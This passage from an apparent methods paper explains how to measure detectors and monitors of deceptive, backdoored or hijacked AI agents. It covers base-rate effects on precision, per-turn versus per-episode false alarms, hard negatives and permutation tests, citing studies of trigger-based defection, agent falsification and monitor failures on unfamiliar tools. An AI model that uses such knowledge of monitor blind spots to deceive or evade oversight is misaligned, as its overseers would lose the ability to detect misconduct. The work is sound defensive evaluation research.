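A test set with the same base rate as real traffic would contain 999 honest responses for each deceptive one. At that rate, most testers could collect only a handful of positives and would learn very little about how many the detector catches. It is better to collect as many positives as possible, measure the two rates, and put them into the formula with each base rate of interest. This is equivalent to weighting the cases differently. With 1,000 deceptive and 1,000 honest responses, a tester can represent a base rate of 0.1% by counting each deceptive response as 0.002 of a case and each honest one as 1.998.

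The alternative to reweighting is to discard positives until the test set has the desired base rate. Abbasi and colleagues did this in an earlier version of their study of hijacked agents. For their main detector at an attack rate of 2%, the confidence interval around average precision was 2.46 times as wide as with reweighting, because a test set with 825 harmless runs can include only about 17 of the 831 attacks at that rate.

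The base rates to report depend on the use. Abbasi and colleagues suggest stating results at attack rates such as 1% to 10%. For the coding model, it would be sensible to include 0.1% and 30%, since the same model could have either rate in different years. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, want tests of defences against impersonation in video and voice calls to report precision at a stated base rate. They also want these tests to report the share of legitimate calls that go ahead undisturbed, because a defence could stop all attacks simply by interrupting every call.

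Srivastav and colleagues put a trigger in half of the 4,000 prompts in their main test set, then examined what would happen if the behaviour were rarer. They deliberately made detection easy by having the covert influence stated openly in a single response. Even so, they concluded that false alarms would overwhelm an audit unless the false-positive rate was extremely low.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) shows how much the choice of base rate can affect a comparison between detectors. Its 1,000 examples describe plans with five to ten steps, and half of the plans lead to something unethical. In one, a university revises its admissions criteria in several defensible steps that favour candidates it has already picked. The detector, usually a prompted language model, sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one and predicts how the plan will end.

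Besides F1 on the balanced test, the paper reports Precision@π, which is the formula above with π set to 8%. Its example has 100 requests, eight of them malicious, and a detector that classifies 90% of each kind correctly. The detector flags about seven malicious requests and nine harmless ones, so only 44% of its alarms are correct.

The next table gives the paper's results for six detectors. The last column is the F1 that follows from the two columns before it.

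| Detector | F1, balanced test | Unethical plans missed | Precision at 8% | F1 at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.84 | 13.9% | 34.9% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.82 | 30.8% | 100% | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.80 | 26.8% | 89.2% | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 0.73 | 31.8% | 44.5% | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 0.63 | 44.5% | 82.8% | 0.66 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.46 | 62.1% | 89.6% | 0.53 |

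Gemma3-27B has the highest F1 of the six on the balanced test and the lowest at a base rate of 8%. It catches the most unethical plans but, judging by its precision, also flags about 14% of the ethical ones. These false positives lower F1 only a little when half of all plans are unethical, but much more when 8% are. The paper reports that letting a model reason before it answers makes it a worse detector. For Qwen3-8B, reasoning lowers F1 on the balanced test but raises it at 8%. For the larger Qwen3 model, reasoning lowers F1 at both base rates.

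*PreAct-Bench* sets a lenient standard for a useful detector, which must miss no more than 25% of unethical plans and have a precision of at least 70%. None of the detectors meets it. The 8% base rate comes from studies of how often people send malicious requests to chatbots, which *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges is not the rate at which models misbehave. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same error rates would give gpt-oss-120B a precision of about 9% and Gemma3-27B a precision of 0.6%.

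The 100% precision for GPT-5.4 needs more caution than the other figures. The model raised no false alarms in the test, so the formula gives 100% at any base rate above zero. A test of this size could easily miss a false-positive rate of 0.1%. That rate would hardly matter if the base rate were 8%, but it would reduce precision to 41% if the base rate were also 0.1%.

### When reweighting gives the wrong answer

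Reweighting changes only the proportions of deceptive and honest responses. It assumes that each kind will have the same distribution of scores in deployment as in the test. The formula is exact, apart from sampling error, only if this assumption holds. Otherwise the result may look precise but won't describe the traffic the detector actually sees.

The change of year alters the base rate, and it can also change the detector's false-positive rate. None of the coding model's harmless responses came from a prompt with the trigger on 31 December, but all 70,000 did on 1 January. Suppose the detector reacts partly to the year and flags 20% of harmless responses to prompts that contain 2024. It would raise 14,000 false alarms instead of 700, and its precision would be 67% instead of 97.6%. A tester can allow for this by measuring the false-positive rate separately for harmless responses to prompts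 with and without the trigger, then weighting the two rates by the proportions expected in use.

Other differences between negatives matter too. In *PreAct-Bench*, GPT-4o's precision at the 8% base rate was 100% in four of the five subject areas but 36.8% on plans about politics. Someone who tested it only on academic and legal plans would have expected no false alarms.

### The study of hijacked agents

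Abbasi and colleagues provide the fullest measurements of these effects, but they studied hijacking, and an agent can follow an attacker's planted instructions without deceiving anyone. The same arithmetic applies to deception because the precision formula uses only a base rate and two measured rates, but the error rates they found do not carry over.

An initial audit covered eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or misbehaving agents. In test sets that included both normal cases and attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the cases. No evaluation varied that share, and six of the eleven did not test the detector on data from a second source.

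The researchers then trained their own detectors on AgentDrift, a synthetic collection of agent runs in five areas, including banking and medicine. They set each threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. Their main detector was a logistic regression that used the names of the tools the agent called and ten features of its behaviour, such as the number of calls.

This detector had an AUROC of 0.879. On new runs, it flagged 77.1% of attacks and 19.2% of negatives. On the test set, where half the runs were attacks, about 80% of its alerts would be true. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one, and an analyst would have to look at 203 of every 1,000 runs. At 0.1%, its precision was 0.004. A small neural network that processed the calls in order had an AUROC of 0.936. Its precision at the 2% rate was 0.238, about three times as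 high, but more than three quarters of its alerts would still be false.

The kind of harmless run used in the test mattered about as much as the attack rate. On AgentDrift, the main detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs and 38.7% of hard negatives, which are harmless runs that resemble attacks.

| Negatives | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary runs only | 0.117 |
| 73% ordinary, 27% hard (the test set) | 0.076 |
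| Hard negatives only | 0.039 |

A tester could therefore raise the reported precision from 0.076 to 0.117 just by leaving out the hard negatives, while keeping the same detector and base rate. Abbasi and colleagues recommend describing the mix of negatives beside every precision figure and reporting the false-positive rate for each kind of negative.

Unfamiliar tools caused a different failure. The researchers hid a growing share of the tool names during testing to simulate an agent moving to an organisation with its own software. They included a third detector that used the ten behavioural features but no tool names.

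| Detector | AUROC, all tools familiar | AUROC, no tools familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| Behaviour and tool names | 0.879 | 0.787 |
| Sequence of calls | 0.936 | 0.674 |

The order reversed, and the detectors changed places when roughly half of the tool calls used familiar tools. The false-positive rate of the sequence detector rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Its training data had contained no unfamiliar tools, so the number it used to represent them was close to arbitrary. When the researchers randomly hid some tool names during training as well, the AUROC with no familiar tools rose to 0.794 and the false-positive rate stayed below 8%. (A similar test on a second benchmark did not consistently reproduce the reversal between the first two detectors, so it may depend partly on how AgentDrift was made.)

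The second benchmark, AgentDojo, contains recorded runs of five commercial models. The detectors trained on AgentDrift fell to chance on these runs, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The same kinds of detector scored between 0.74 and 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo runs, so the task was learnable. The main detector trained on AgentDrift flagged attacks and harmless runs equally often on AgentDojo, so its precision at a 2% attack rate was 2%, the same as random guessing. The estimate from reweighting the AgentDrift results had been 7.6%.

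A text classifier failed even more completely. On AgentDrift it had an AUROC of 0.999 and flagged no harmless runs, so its calculated precision was 100% at any attack rate. On AgentDojo it flagged nothing. The classifier had learned the wording that AgentDrift's generating program used for each kind of run. For instance, the string "2026" appeared in 74% of harmless training runs but only 5% of attacks. AgentDojo has a similar weakness, since searching for five fixed phrases used by its attackers gives an AUROC of 0.998.

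One detector, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did transfer. It uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action serves a goal the user never set. The researchers did not train it on either benchmark. Using an open Llama model, it had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo. At its own decision rule, it flagged 90% of hijacked runs and 17.3% of harmless ones, which gives a precision of 9.6% at an attack rate of 2%.

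With Claude Sonnet 5.5 in place of Llama, the monitor flagged only 3.8% of AgentDojo's harmless runs, and precision rose to 32%. On AgentDrift, the same monitor and rule flagged 31.3% of the negatives, and precision was 5.4%. Both precision figures assume a 2% attack rate, and the monitor caught 88% of attacks on one benchmark and 87% on the other, so almost all of the difference in precision came from how often it flagged negatives. Abbasi and colleagues advise security teams to check a detector's threshold on their own traffic before trusting its alerts.

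## How low must the false-positive rate be, and on what is it measured?

An alarm multiplies the odds of deception by the likelihood ratio, TPR/FPR, so whether the alarm is worth reading depends on this ratio. A random guesser flags deceptive and honest responses equally often, so its ratio is 1 and its alarms leave the odds unchanged. The detector in the running example has a ratio of 95.

At a base rate of 0.1%, the odds of deception are 1 to 999, so half the alarms are true only if the true-positive rate is 999 times the false-positive rate. A detector that catches 95% of defections therefore needs a false-positive rate of 0.95/999, or about 0.095%, less than a tenth of the rate in the example. It would then raise 95 true alarms and 95 false ones among the 100,000 responses. For nine in ten alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.011%, or about 11 false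 alarms.

Catching more defections barely raises this limit. A detector that caught all 100 could have a false-positive rate of 0.1% instead of 0.095%. As a rule of thumb, when deception is rare, most alarms will be false unless the false-positive rate is below the base rate.

### How many alarms people can read

Teams often have a clearer idea of how many alarms they can review than of what precision they want. At five minutes each, the 1,094 alarms from the running example's detector would take about 91 hours to review. Suppose the team has time for only 200 alarms per 100,000 responses. At a base rate of 0.1%, up to 100 of those alarms could be true. That leaves 100 for false alarms, so the false-positive rate can be at most 0.1%. If defections are rarer, the limit rises towards 0.2%.

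A budget also caps the number of defections the team can find. If the team can read only 50 alarms, it will find at most 50 of the 100 defections, however good the detector is.

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors that watch AI agents for misuse. They measured how many harmful transcripts each monitor caught while flagging no more than 10% of harmless ones. They argue that review capacity sets this kind of limit in practice. When misuse is rare, they add, almost all alarms come from harmless transcripts, so limiting false alarms is nearly the same as limiting all alarms. They also cite earlier work that let people review 2% of transcripts. For the 100,000 responses, a 2% false-positive rate would mean about 2,000 false alarms, and a 10% rate nearly 10,000.

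### What a high AUROC can hide

When deception is rare, the false-positive rates that matter occupy a tiny part of the ROC curve. A detector that catches no deception until its false-positive rate reaches 2%, and all of it from there on, would have an AUROC of 0.98. Yet at a base rate of 0.1%, no more than about 5% of its alarms would be true, and at a false-positive rate of 0.095% it would catch no deception.

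The probes that Zhang and colleagues trained for AgentDecept, their test of agents on everyday tasks, have some of the same weakness. One probe detects falsification, an explicit claim that the record of the run contradicts. On 332 runs by Google's Gemini models, 37 of which contained falsification, its AUROC was 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the 37 at a threshold set for a 2% false-positive rate, but only 18.9%, or seven runs, at 1%. A combined detector for falsification, concealment and evasive wording had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 35.9% at the 2% rate and 17.9% at 1%.

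Even an AUROC of 99.5% may not be enough. *Telling FIBS* reports that score for a probe distinguishing false denials of a hidden goal from true ones. With a threshold chosen on the probe's usual kind of data, it flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones, a likelihood ratio of 31. If one denial in 1,000 were false, only about 3% of the flagged denials would be false.

Choosing between detectors by AUROC can also select the less useful one. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) trained a detector to predict whether a model would refuse a request, then trained a second version specifically for false-positive rates up to 10%. The second version had a lower AUROC (0.918 vs. 0.934), but at a threshold meant to give a 10% false-positive rate, it caught more refusals (81.1% vs. 77.8%) with a lower false-positive rate (6.7% vs. 8.7%). This result is exploratory because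 Gao had already looked at the test results. A version trained for a 5% rate also caught fewer refusals than the original.

### False alarms per turn and per transcript

A detector that scores every turn of a conversation has a new chance to raise a false alarm at each one. If its false-positive rate per turn is p and its errors are independent, an honest transcript with n turns gets at least one false alarm with probability

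1 − (1−p)^n.

A rate of 1% per turn becomes 18% over 20 turns.

| Rate per turn | 5 turns | 10 turns | 20 turns | 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% | 99.4% |

To flag only 1% of honest 20-turn transcripts, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05% per turn. False alarms tend to cluster in the same transcripts, which makes the rate per transcript lower than in the table. Gao notes that without independence, the rate per transcript can be anywhere from p to np, where p is the rate per turn and n is the number of turns. With a 1% rate per turn and 20 turns, that is 1% to 20%. More data on individual turns can't narrow this range, because it doesn't show how the alarms are spread across transcripts.

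A detector also gets several chances to flag a deceptive transcript, so a detection rate per transcript is not comparable to a false-positive rate per turn. Someone who flagged 1% of turns at random would flag at least one turn in 18% of deceptive 20-turn transcripts. Dividing 18% by 1% would give random guessing an apparent likelihood ratio of 18.

AgentDecept's results mix the two units. Zhang and colleagues count a deceptive run as caught if any token in it scores above the threshold, but they set the threshold by the share of neutral turns it flags. Runs average 16 turns, and random alarms on 1%, 2% and 5% of turns would flag about 15%, 28% and 56% of runs that long. The falsification probe caught 18.9%, 56.8% and 100% at the same per-turn rates. Its 18.9% is therefore much closer to chance than it appears when compared with the 1% false-positive rate.

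The false-positive rate per run is missing, but the AUROC puts an upper limit on it. The AUROC appears to compare whole runs, judging by the counts of positives and negatives. At the 2% threshold, 43% of the falsifying runs raised no alarm, so any honest run that raised one ranked above all of them. If a share F of honest runs raised an alarm, these pairs alone would put the AUROC at least 0.43 × F below 1. It is 0.021 below 1, so F can't be more than about 5%. The probe's likelihood ratio per run would then be at least 11, which is clearly better than chance. Its false alarms were probably concentrated in a few runs.

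### Calls and episodes in a measured case

Raghav reports rates per episode and per call for the probe that predicts when an agent will give away a secret. An episode is one conversation in which another agent asks for the secret, and a call is one request to the model. In a refusing episode, the agent never gives the secret away.

The looser threshold in the table should flag 5% of calls in control episodes, where nobody asks for the secret. The stricter one flags about 5% of refusing episodes. The counts come from new episodes with Qwen3-32B, and the likelihood ratios are calculated from those counts.

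| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking calls caught | 31 of 38 (82%) | 8 of 38 (21%) |
| Calls flagged in refusing episodes | 77 of 1,407 (5.5%) | 2 of 1,407 (0.1%) |
| Likelihood ratio per call | 15 | 148 |
| Leaking episodes caught by the first leak | 33 of 38 (87%) | 10 of 38 (26%) |
| Refusing episodes flagged | 30 of 51 (59%) | 2 of 51 (4%) |
| Likelihood ratio per episode | 1.5 | 6.7 |

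With the looser threshold, an alarm on a call multiplies the odds of a leak in that call by 15, but an alarm anywhere in an episode multiplies the odds of a leak in that episode by only 1.5. Refusing episodes had a median of 23 calls. If false alarms had occurred independently at a 5% rate, about 69% of these episodes would have had at least one. Only 59% did, so the false alarms were somewhat clustered.

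The ratio of 1.5 slightly understates how much better the probe does than random guessing. Raghav stopped scoring each leaking episode at its first leak, so those episodes averaged 11 scored calls, compared with 28 in refusing episodes. Random alarms would have hit a larger share of the refusing episodes, giving a ratio below 1. The ratio of 148 is very uncertain because it depends on two false alarms, and Raghav chose the stricter threshold on these same episodes to illustrate the trade-off.

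Whether to measure the false-positive rate per call or per episode depends on what an alarm does. The rate per call determines the workload if an alarm sends one call to a reviewer, while the rate per episode determines how much harmless work is interrupted if an alarm halts the agent. The looser threshold would halt the agent in most episodes where it would not have leaked anything, and the stricter one would miss almost three quarters of the episodes with leaks.

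Counting by episode can also make a weak detector look better than it is. The prompted commercial model in this test caught only 10 of the 38 leaking calls but 28 of the 38 leaking episodes, because an alarm on any earlier call in the episode also counts. It also flagged 31 of the 51 refusing episodes, so its true-positive rate per episode was only 1.2 times its false-positive rate.

Pramod and colleagues guard against such lucky alarms by counting the first alarm as timely only if it falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the step that completes the harm. In one of their tests, attacks split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. A monitor that read the whole conversation and judged the agent's current action caught 94% of harmful transcripts within the 10% budget, but at best 43% of them had a timely first alarm. Most of the badly timed alarms came too early.

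Requiring a second detector to agree would remove many false alarms if the two detectors made independent mistakes. Raghav paired the probe with the text classifier and with the prompted model, halting an episode only when both detectors flagged the same call. When at most 5% of refusing episodes could be halted, the best pair caught nine leaking episodes, while the probe alone caught ten. At such strict thresholds, the second detector missed most leaks, so requiring it to agree discarded true alarms.

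### Which honest cases to count

A false-positive rate also depends on which negatives the tester uses, and a pooled rate can hide a serious weakness. In the earlier example, the trigger appears in 200 of 100,000 requests and causes deception half the time, which leaves 100 hard negatives, where the trigger is present but the model doesn't deceive. A detector that flags all of these adds only 0.1 percentage points to its overall false-positive rate. But for half its alarms to be true, it can raise at most 95 false alarms in total, and the hard negatives alone exceed that.

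A tester should therefore report a separate false-positive rate for each kind of negative. The table gives examples for a detector that looks for the coding model's defections.

| Kind of negative | Example | What a high rate would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | A history question in 2023 | The detector will overwhelm its reviewers |
| Trigger without defection | A history question in 2024 | It recognises the trigger |
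| Near-trigger | A coding question in 2023 that mentions 2024, answered safely | It recognises something close to the trigger |
| Honest mistake | Vulnerable code from a model with no backdoor | It recognises errors |
| Fiction and role-play | A story with a lying narrator | It recognises false statements, whatever their purpose |
| Refusal | The model declines to write malware | It recognises a dangerous subject |

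False-positive rates can vary widely even among similar cases. At the looser threshold, Raghav's probe flagged 1.9% of calls in refusing episodes when the secret was a reserve price for a purchase, but 14.3% when it was an integration code. A text-based detector in Gao's study flagged 2.7% of all cases with harmless attempts, but 14.3% of those involving the workplace chat program Slack. The detector raised only two false alarms, both in the Slack cases, so the Slack figure is a rough estimate.

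AgentDecept provides useful comparisons for honest mistakes. Zhang and colleagues do not count an agent as deceptive if it fails at a task and says so. When a return label was unreadable, one agent faked the label, but another told the user about the problem. A detector that flags both has probably detected the failed task rather than the deception. Testing it only against successful honest runs would not reveal this.

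Fiction is harder to label. Natarajan and colleagues found that their baseline deception probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, while a probe trained on overt lies correctly did not. They suggest that the baseline probe may have scored the honest answer as deceptive because the role called for a lie. Smith and colleagues point out that fiction arguably isn't false, so it is unclear what score a well-calibrated falsehood detector should give it. A tester has to decide how to label such cases before running the detector, and reporting a separate false-positive rate for them lets readers who disagree with the labels recalculate the result.

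Refusals cause many false alarms in tests for misuse. Pramod and colleagues took harmful transcripts, cut them off at the agent's first harmful commitment, and had the agent refuse instead. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these altered transcripts, while the allowed rate for ordinary harmless transcripts was 10%. A monitor that judged the whole conversation gave most refusal messages suspicion scores between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10. A deception detector could likewise flag a model that openly refuses to deceive someone.

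Long transcripts need their own negatives. *Telling FIBS* uses every step of its honest runs as a negative, as well as the steps of its sabotage runs before the sabotage begins. These pre-sabotage steps come from the same runs as the positives, so a detector can't do well just by recognising which runs include a hidden task. In the longer runs, the detector raised false alarms unless its follow-up question was specific, so *Telling FIBS* asks whether the agent worked towards a hidden side task. In the other set of runs, it asks whether the agent did anything the user had not requested.

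### Setting the threshold without deceptive examples

A tester can set a false-positive rate using only honest responses, which matters because nobody has a supply of real defections from an unknown sleeper agent. The tester scores a large number of honest responses and chooses a threshold that only the permitted share exceeds. With a limit of 0.1% and 100,000 honest responses, only 100 may score above the threshold. If an alarm will halt a whole transcript, the tester should take the highest score in each honest transcript and set the threshold on those maximums. The tester can then use model organisms to estimate how many defections the detector catches at that threshold, though other defections may be harder to catch.

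An error in setting the threshold can make a detector look much better than it is. Apollo Research reported that its deception probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports a discrepancy in the released code for calibrating the threshold. With that corrected, the probe caught 73.2%.

The honest cases must be ones the detector wasn't trained on, because it tends to produce fewer false positives on its training data than on new data. When Raghav used the training episodes to set the stricter threshold, the probe flagged 29% of refusing episodes in the test instead of about 5%.

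The harmless examples used to measure the false-positive rate must also resemble the traffic on which people will use the detector. Gao tested probes that predict whether an agent will follow an attacker's planted instructions. Each case was ten attempts at the same task, and it counted as a false alarm if the probe flagged any harmless attempt. Gao used 100 separate cases to set a threshold meant to flag no more than 10%. In the test, the main probe flagged 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. Gao calculated that so many false alarms would occur only about 0.2% of the time if both sets of cases came from the same distribution.

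Another probe in the same test erred in the opposite direction, with a false-positive rate of zero at the threshold meant to give 5%. It raised no alarms at all at that threshold, so it missed all 38 cases in which the agent followed the attacker, despite an AUROC of 0.922 across individual attempts. A tester therefore can't judge a detector by a false-positive rate of zero without also checking how many positives it caught at the same threshold.

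### When honest cases tie at the top score

Some detectors can't reach a low false-positive rate unless they flag nothing at all. If 5% of honest responses receive the maximum score, any threshold low enough to flag anything flags at least that 5%. The trigger-spotter described earlier, which scored 1 for prompts with 2024 and 0 for all others, had an AUROC of 0.995 on ordinary traffic, but no threshold could bring its false-positive rate below 1% without making it flag nothing.

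Prompted judges often have this problem because they rate suspicion on a short scale. The monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested gave scores from 1 to 10. When an attacker had planted instructions in an email or another tool result, two monitors that judged the content of the conversation could not flag anything without also flagging 63% and 86% of the harmless transcripts, because they gave many of these the highest possible score. The harmless transcripts were hard negatives. They contained the attacker's instructions, but the agent had refused to follow them.

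Breaking ties at random would bring the number of alarms within budget, but it would discard true and false alarms in equal proportion, so the likelihood ratio would not change. A finer scale helps only if it separates the tied cases. Pramod and colleagues averaged five ratings for each message, which allows scores between whole numbers, but these two monitors still had no threshold within the 10% budget. For such monitors, they report the lowest false-positive rate that any threshold can reach.

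## How many examples show that a detector beats chance?

For most purposes, a test with 100,000 responses, ten of them defections, has a sample size of ten. AUROC compares every defection with every honest response, which gives almost a million pairs, but all of them reuse the same ten defections. More honest responses would show more precisely where those ten rank, but not how an eleventh defection would have scored.

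### How far a guesser can stray from 0.5

Suppose a detector scores responses at random, and a test has m positives and a huge number of negatives. Each positive outscores some share of the negatives, and that share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A number of this kind has a variance of 1/12. AUROC is the average of m such shares, so its variance is 1/(12m). For a limited number of negatives, n, Dowding and Haufe (2017), in *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics*, give the full formula:

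variance = (m + n + 1) / (12mn).

The standard deviation is the square root of this variance. Once a test has about 20 cases in total, the guesser's AUROC roughly follows a normal distribution, so it falls within 1.96 standard deviations of 0.5 in 95% of tests.

| Positives | Negatives | Standard deviation | Range of 95% of guessers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.132 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.092 | 0.32 to 0.68 |
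| 10 | 100,000 | 0.091 | 0.32 to 0.68 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.041 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.030 | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| 100 | 99,900 | 0.029 | 0.44 to 0.56 |

With ten positives, an AUROC of 0.65 is only weak evidence that a detector beats chance, and 99,000 extra negatives don't change that. Even with plenty of negatives, a tester needs about 50 positives for an 80% chance of distinguishing a true AUROC of 0.6 from guessing (one-sided test at the 5% level), and about 200 for a true AUROC of 0.55.

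Accuracy varies just as much in small tests. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, a guide for psychiatric imaging, cites work by Combrisson and Jerbi in which two-class classifiers reached 70% accuracy even though the labels were uninformative.

The variance formula assumes that deceptive and honest responses have the same distribution of scores, which is stricter than assuming an AUROC of 0.5. *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (2025) covers the broader case. For example, a detector could give half the deceptive responses a very high score, the other half a very low one, and every honest response something in between. Its scores depend on whether a response is deceptive, but its true AUROC is 0.5. The variance is 1/(4m), three times what the formula gives. With 100 positives, this detector's measured AUROC would often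 fall outside the range in the table, even though it ranks responses no better than chance.

The formula also applies only to cases not used to build the detector. A probe with thousands of activations as input can usually separate 40 training examples perfectly, however they are labeled.

For a detector that beats chance, the variance of its measured AUROC depends on how good the detector is. Dowding and Haufe's approximation of this variance gives a 95% interval from 0.86 to 1.04 for an AUROC of 0.95 with ten positives and 1,000 negatives. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so the normal distribution is a poor approximation here. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such intervals for any language-model test with fewer than a few hundred data points.

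### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test needs no formula for the variance. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, describe it as a way to check whether a classifier has found a real class structure. For a finished detector, it has four steps:

1. Compute the AUROC with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the cases, keeping the numbers of positives and negatives the same.
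3. Recompute the AUROC with the shuffled labels, and repeat many times.
4. Count how often a shuffled AUROC is at least as high as the real one.

This can be done by hand for the five responses used earlier to explain AUROC. The deceptive ones scored 0.9 and 0.4, the honest ones scored 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the AUROC was 0.83. Of the ten ways to label two of the five responses "deceptive", two give an AUROC of 0.83 or more, so a guesser would do at least this well 20% of the time. A guesser would get a perfect AUROC 10% of the time, so no result on a test this small could rule out guessing at the usual 5% level.

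With more cases, there are too many labellings to list, so the tester draws B of them at random and computes

p = (1 + number of shuffles that match or beat the real AUROC) / (1 + B).

The added 1s count the real labelling, because it is also one of the possible labellings. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that many programs leave them out, which understates p by about 1/B and can produce a p-value of exactly zero. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact if the tester draws the shuffles in certain ways.

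Shuffling labels within groups, as in the earlier within-cell check, can also measure how much of a score comes from a known cue. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2018), in *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*, tried to detect Parkinson's disease from the way people walked. The patients tended to be older than the healthy participants. Their classifiers had AUROCs above 0.81 on a test set of 331 patients and 1,255 others. On that set, 95% of guessers would score between 0.47 and 0.53. But when they shuffled the labels only among people of the same sex and age group and retrained, the AUROC still averaged about 0.7. They estimated that the disease alone accounted for an AUROC of about 0.66.

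### Repeating every choice in each shuffle

If a tester tries 40 layers, picks the best and shuffles the labels only at that layer, they are comparing the best of 40 attempts with the typical result of guessing at one layer. The fix is to retrain the probe at all 40 layers after each shuffle, pick the best layer and record its AUROC. Any other choice made using the labels, such as picking the best of 1,000 random directions, must also be repeated in each shuffle.

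*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses a permutation test to check whether its probes separate true statements from false ones better than chance. The statements come in pairs, so each shuffle randomly swaps the "true" and "false" labels within pairs. The whole analysis is then repeated, including the search through 29 layers. None of the 200 shuffles reached the score obtained with the real labels, which gives p = 1/201, or about 0.005.

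Picking the best layer can raise the score a probe gets by chance. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to detect correctness in medical question-answering. With shuffled labels, the mean AUROC over all layers was 0.488, but the AUROC at the best layer averaged 0.557 across 16 combinations of model and writing style, and reached 0.622 in one of them. Probes trained on the real labels still did better, scoring between 0.71 and 0.77, but a score of 0.60 would have been very weak evidence that they beat chance.

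Only steps that use the labels need repeating each time the labels are shuffled. In *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), the researchers didn't redo their rescaling of the activations in some tests because it doesn't depend on labels. Where they had tuned a classifier setting on labelled data, they tuned it again in each of 1,000 shuffles.

Testing a probe against shuffled labels can take a lot of computing, though not always. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses a type of linear probe whose predictions for new labels need only one matrix multiplication. The paper estimates that 1,000 shuffles over 24 layers, with 1,000 examples in each of two sets, would take seconds on a laptop. Logistic regression, the usual choice for deception probes, has no such shortcut.

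Among 20 guessers with independent scores, the chance that at least one gets p < 0.05 is 64%. If the tester has a separate p-value for each detector, a simpler way to correct for this is Holm's method, which Abbasi and colleagues use. It sorts the k p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k−1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. With 20 detectors, the smallest must be at most 0.0025. A test with 200 shuffles can't produce a p-value that low, so the tester would need at least 399. Taking the best score within each shuffle is usually more sensitive for comparing layers, because neighbouring layers give similar results and Holm's method doesn't account for that.

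Choosing the best layer matters little when all the layers do well. Kumar chose the best layer from models with 26 to 62 layers, but every layer beyond the first 30% of each network had an AUROC above 0.996.

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports a probe whose AUROC was 0.98 at one layer and 0.53 at another. At any fixed layer, the AUROC barely changed when the researchers regenerated the data or retrained the probe. Any fixed direction in the activations has a stable AUROC, even an arbitrary one, so this stability does not prove that the probe found a real signal. Many of the probe's AUROCs were no more extreme than those of arbitrary directions, even the 0.18 at one layer. Label shuffling tests whether the probe's scores are related to the labels, but testing whether the probe found anything special requires a comparison with other directions.

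### Counting prompts and triggers

All the calculations so far treat responses as independent. Responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so 20 of them carry less information than 20 responses to different prompts. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the values that language models express, applies a correction from survey research called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(k − 1),

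where k is the number of responses per prompt and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same prompt. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If 100 defections come from five prompts and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 10.5 and the 100 defections are worth about ten. Generating thousands more from the same five prompts could never raise that above ten. Following Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), *GYROval* recommends averaging the answers to each question first and calculating the error from those averages.

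Triggers create the same problem on a larger scale. With a thousand responses to the year 2024, we can measure very precisely how well a detector works on that trigger, but together they provide only one test of whether it generalises to new triggers.

If a detector is guessing, its AUROC on each held-out trigger is as likely to be below 0.5 as above it. The probability that it scores above 0.5 on all five of five independent triggers is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%. For four triggers the probability is 1/16, so this test needs at least five to reach the 5% level. If the detector scores below 0.5 on one trigger, the test needs at least eight in total, since a guessing detector scores above 0.5 on seven or more of eight with probability 9/256, or 3.5%.

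The earlier example of leave-one-trigger-out testing passes this test because all five AUROCs were above 0.5. They were 0.98, 0.97 and 0.98 on three years, 0.55 on a phrase and 0.52 on a type of user. But with 100 positives per trigger, guessing could produce the last two scores. The three years are also hardly independent. If they count as one kind of trigger, the detector succeeded on three kinds out of three, which guessing would do one time in eight.

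Resampling, or bootstrapping, puts an interval around the average AUROC. To resample by trigger, the tester draws five triggers at random from the original five, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. They keep all the responses to each trigger drawn, compute the average AUROC, and repeat this a few thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. To resample by prompt, they keep the five triggers and draw prompts within each one.

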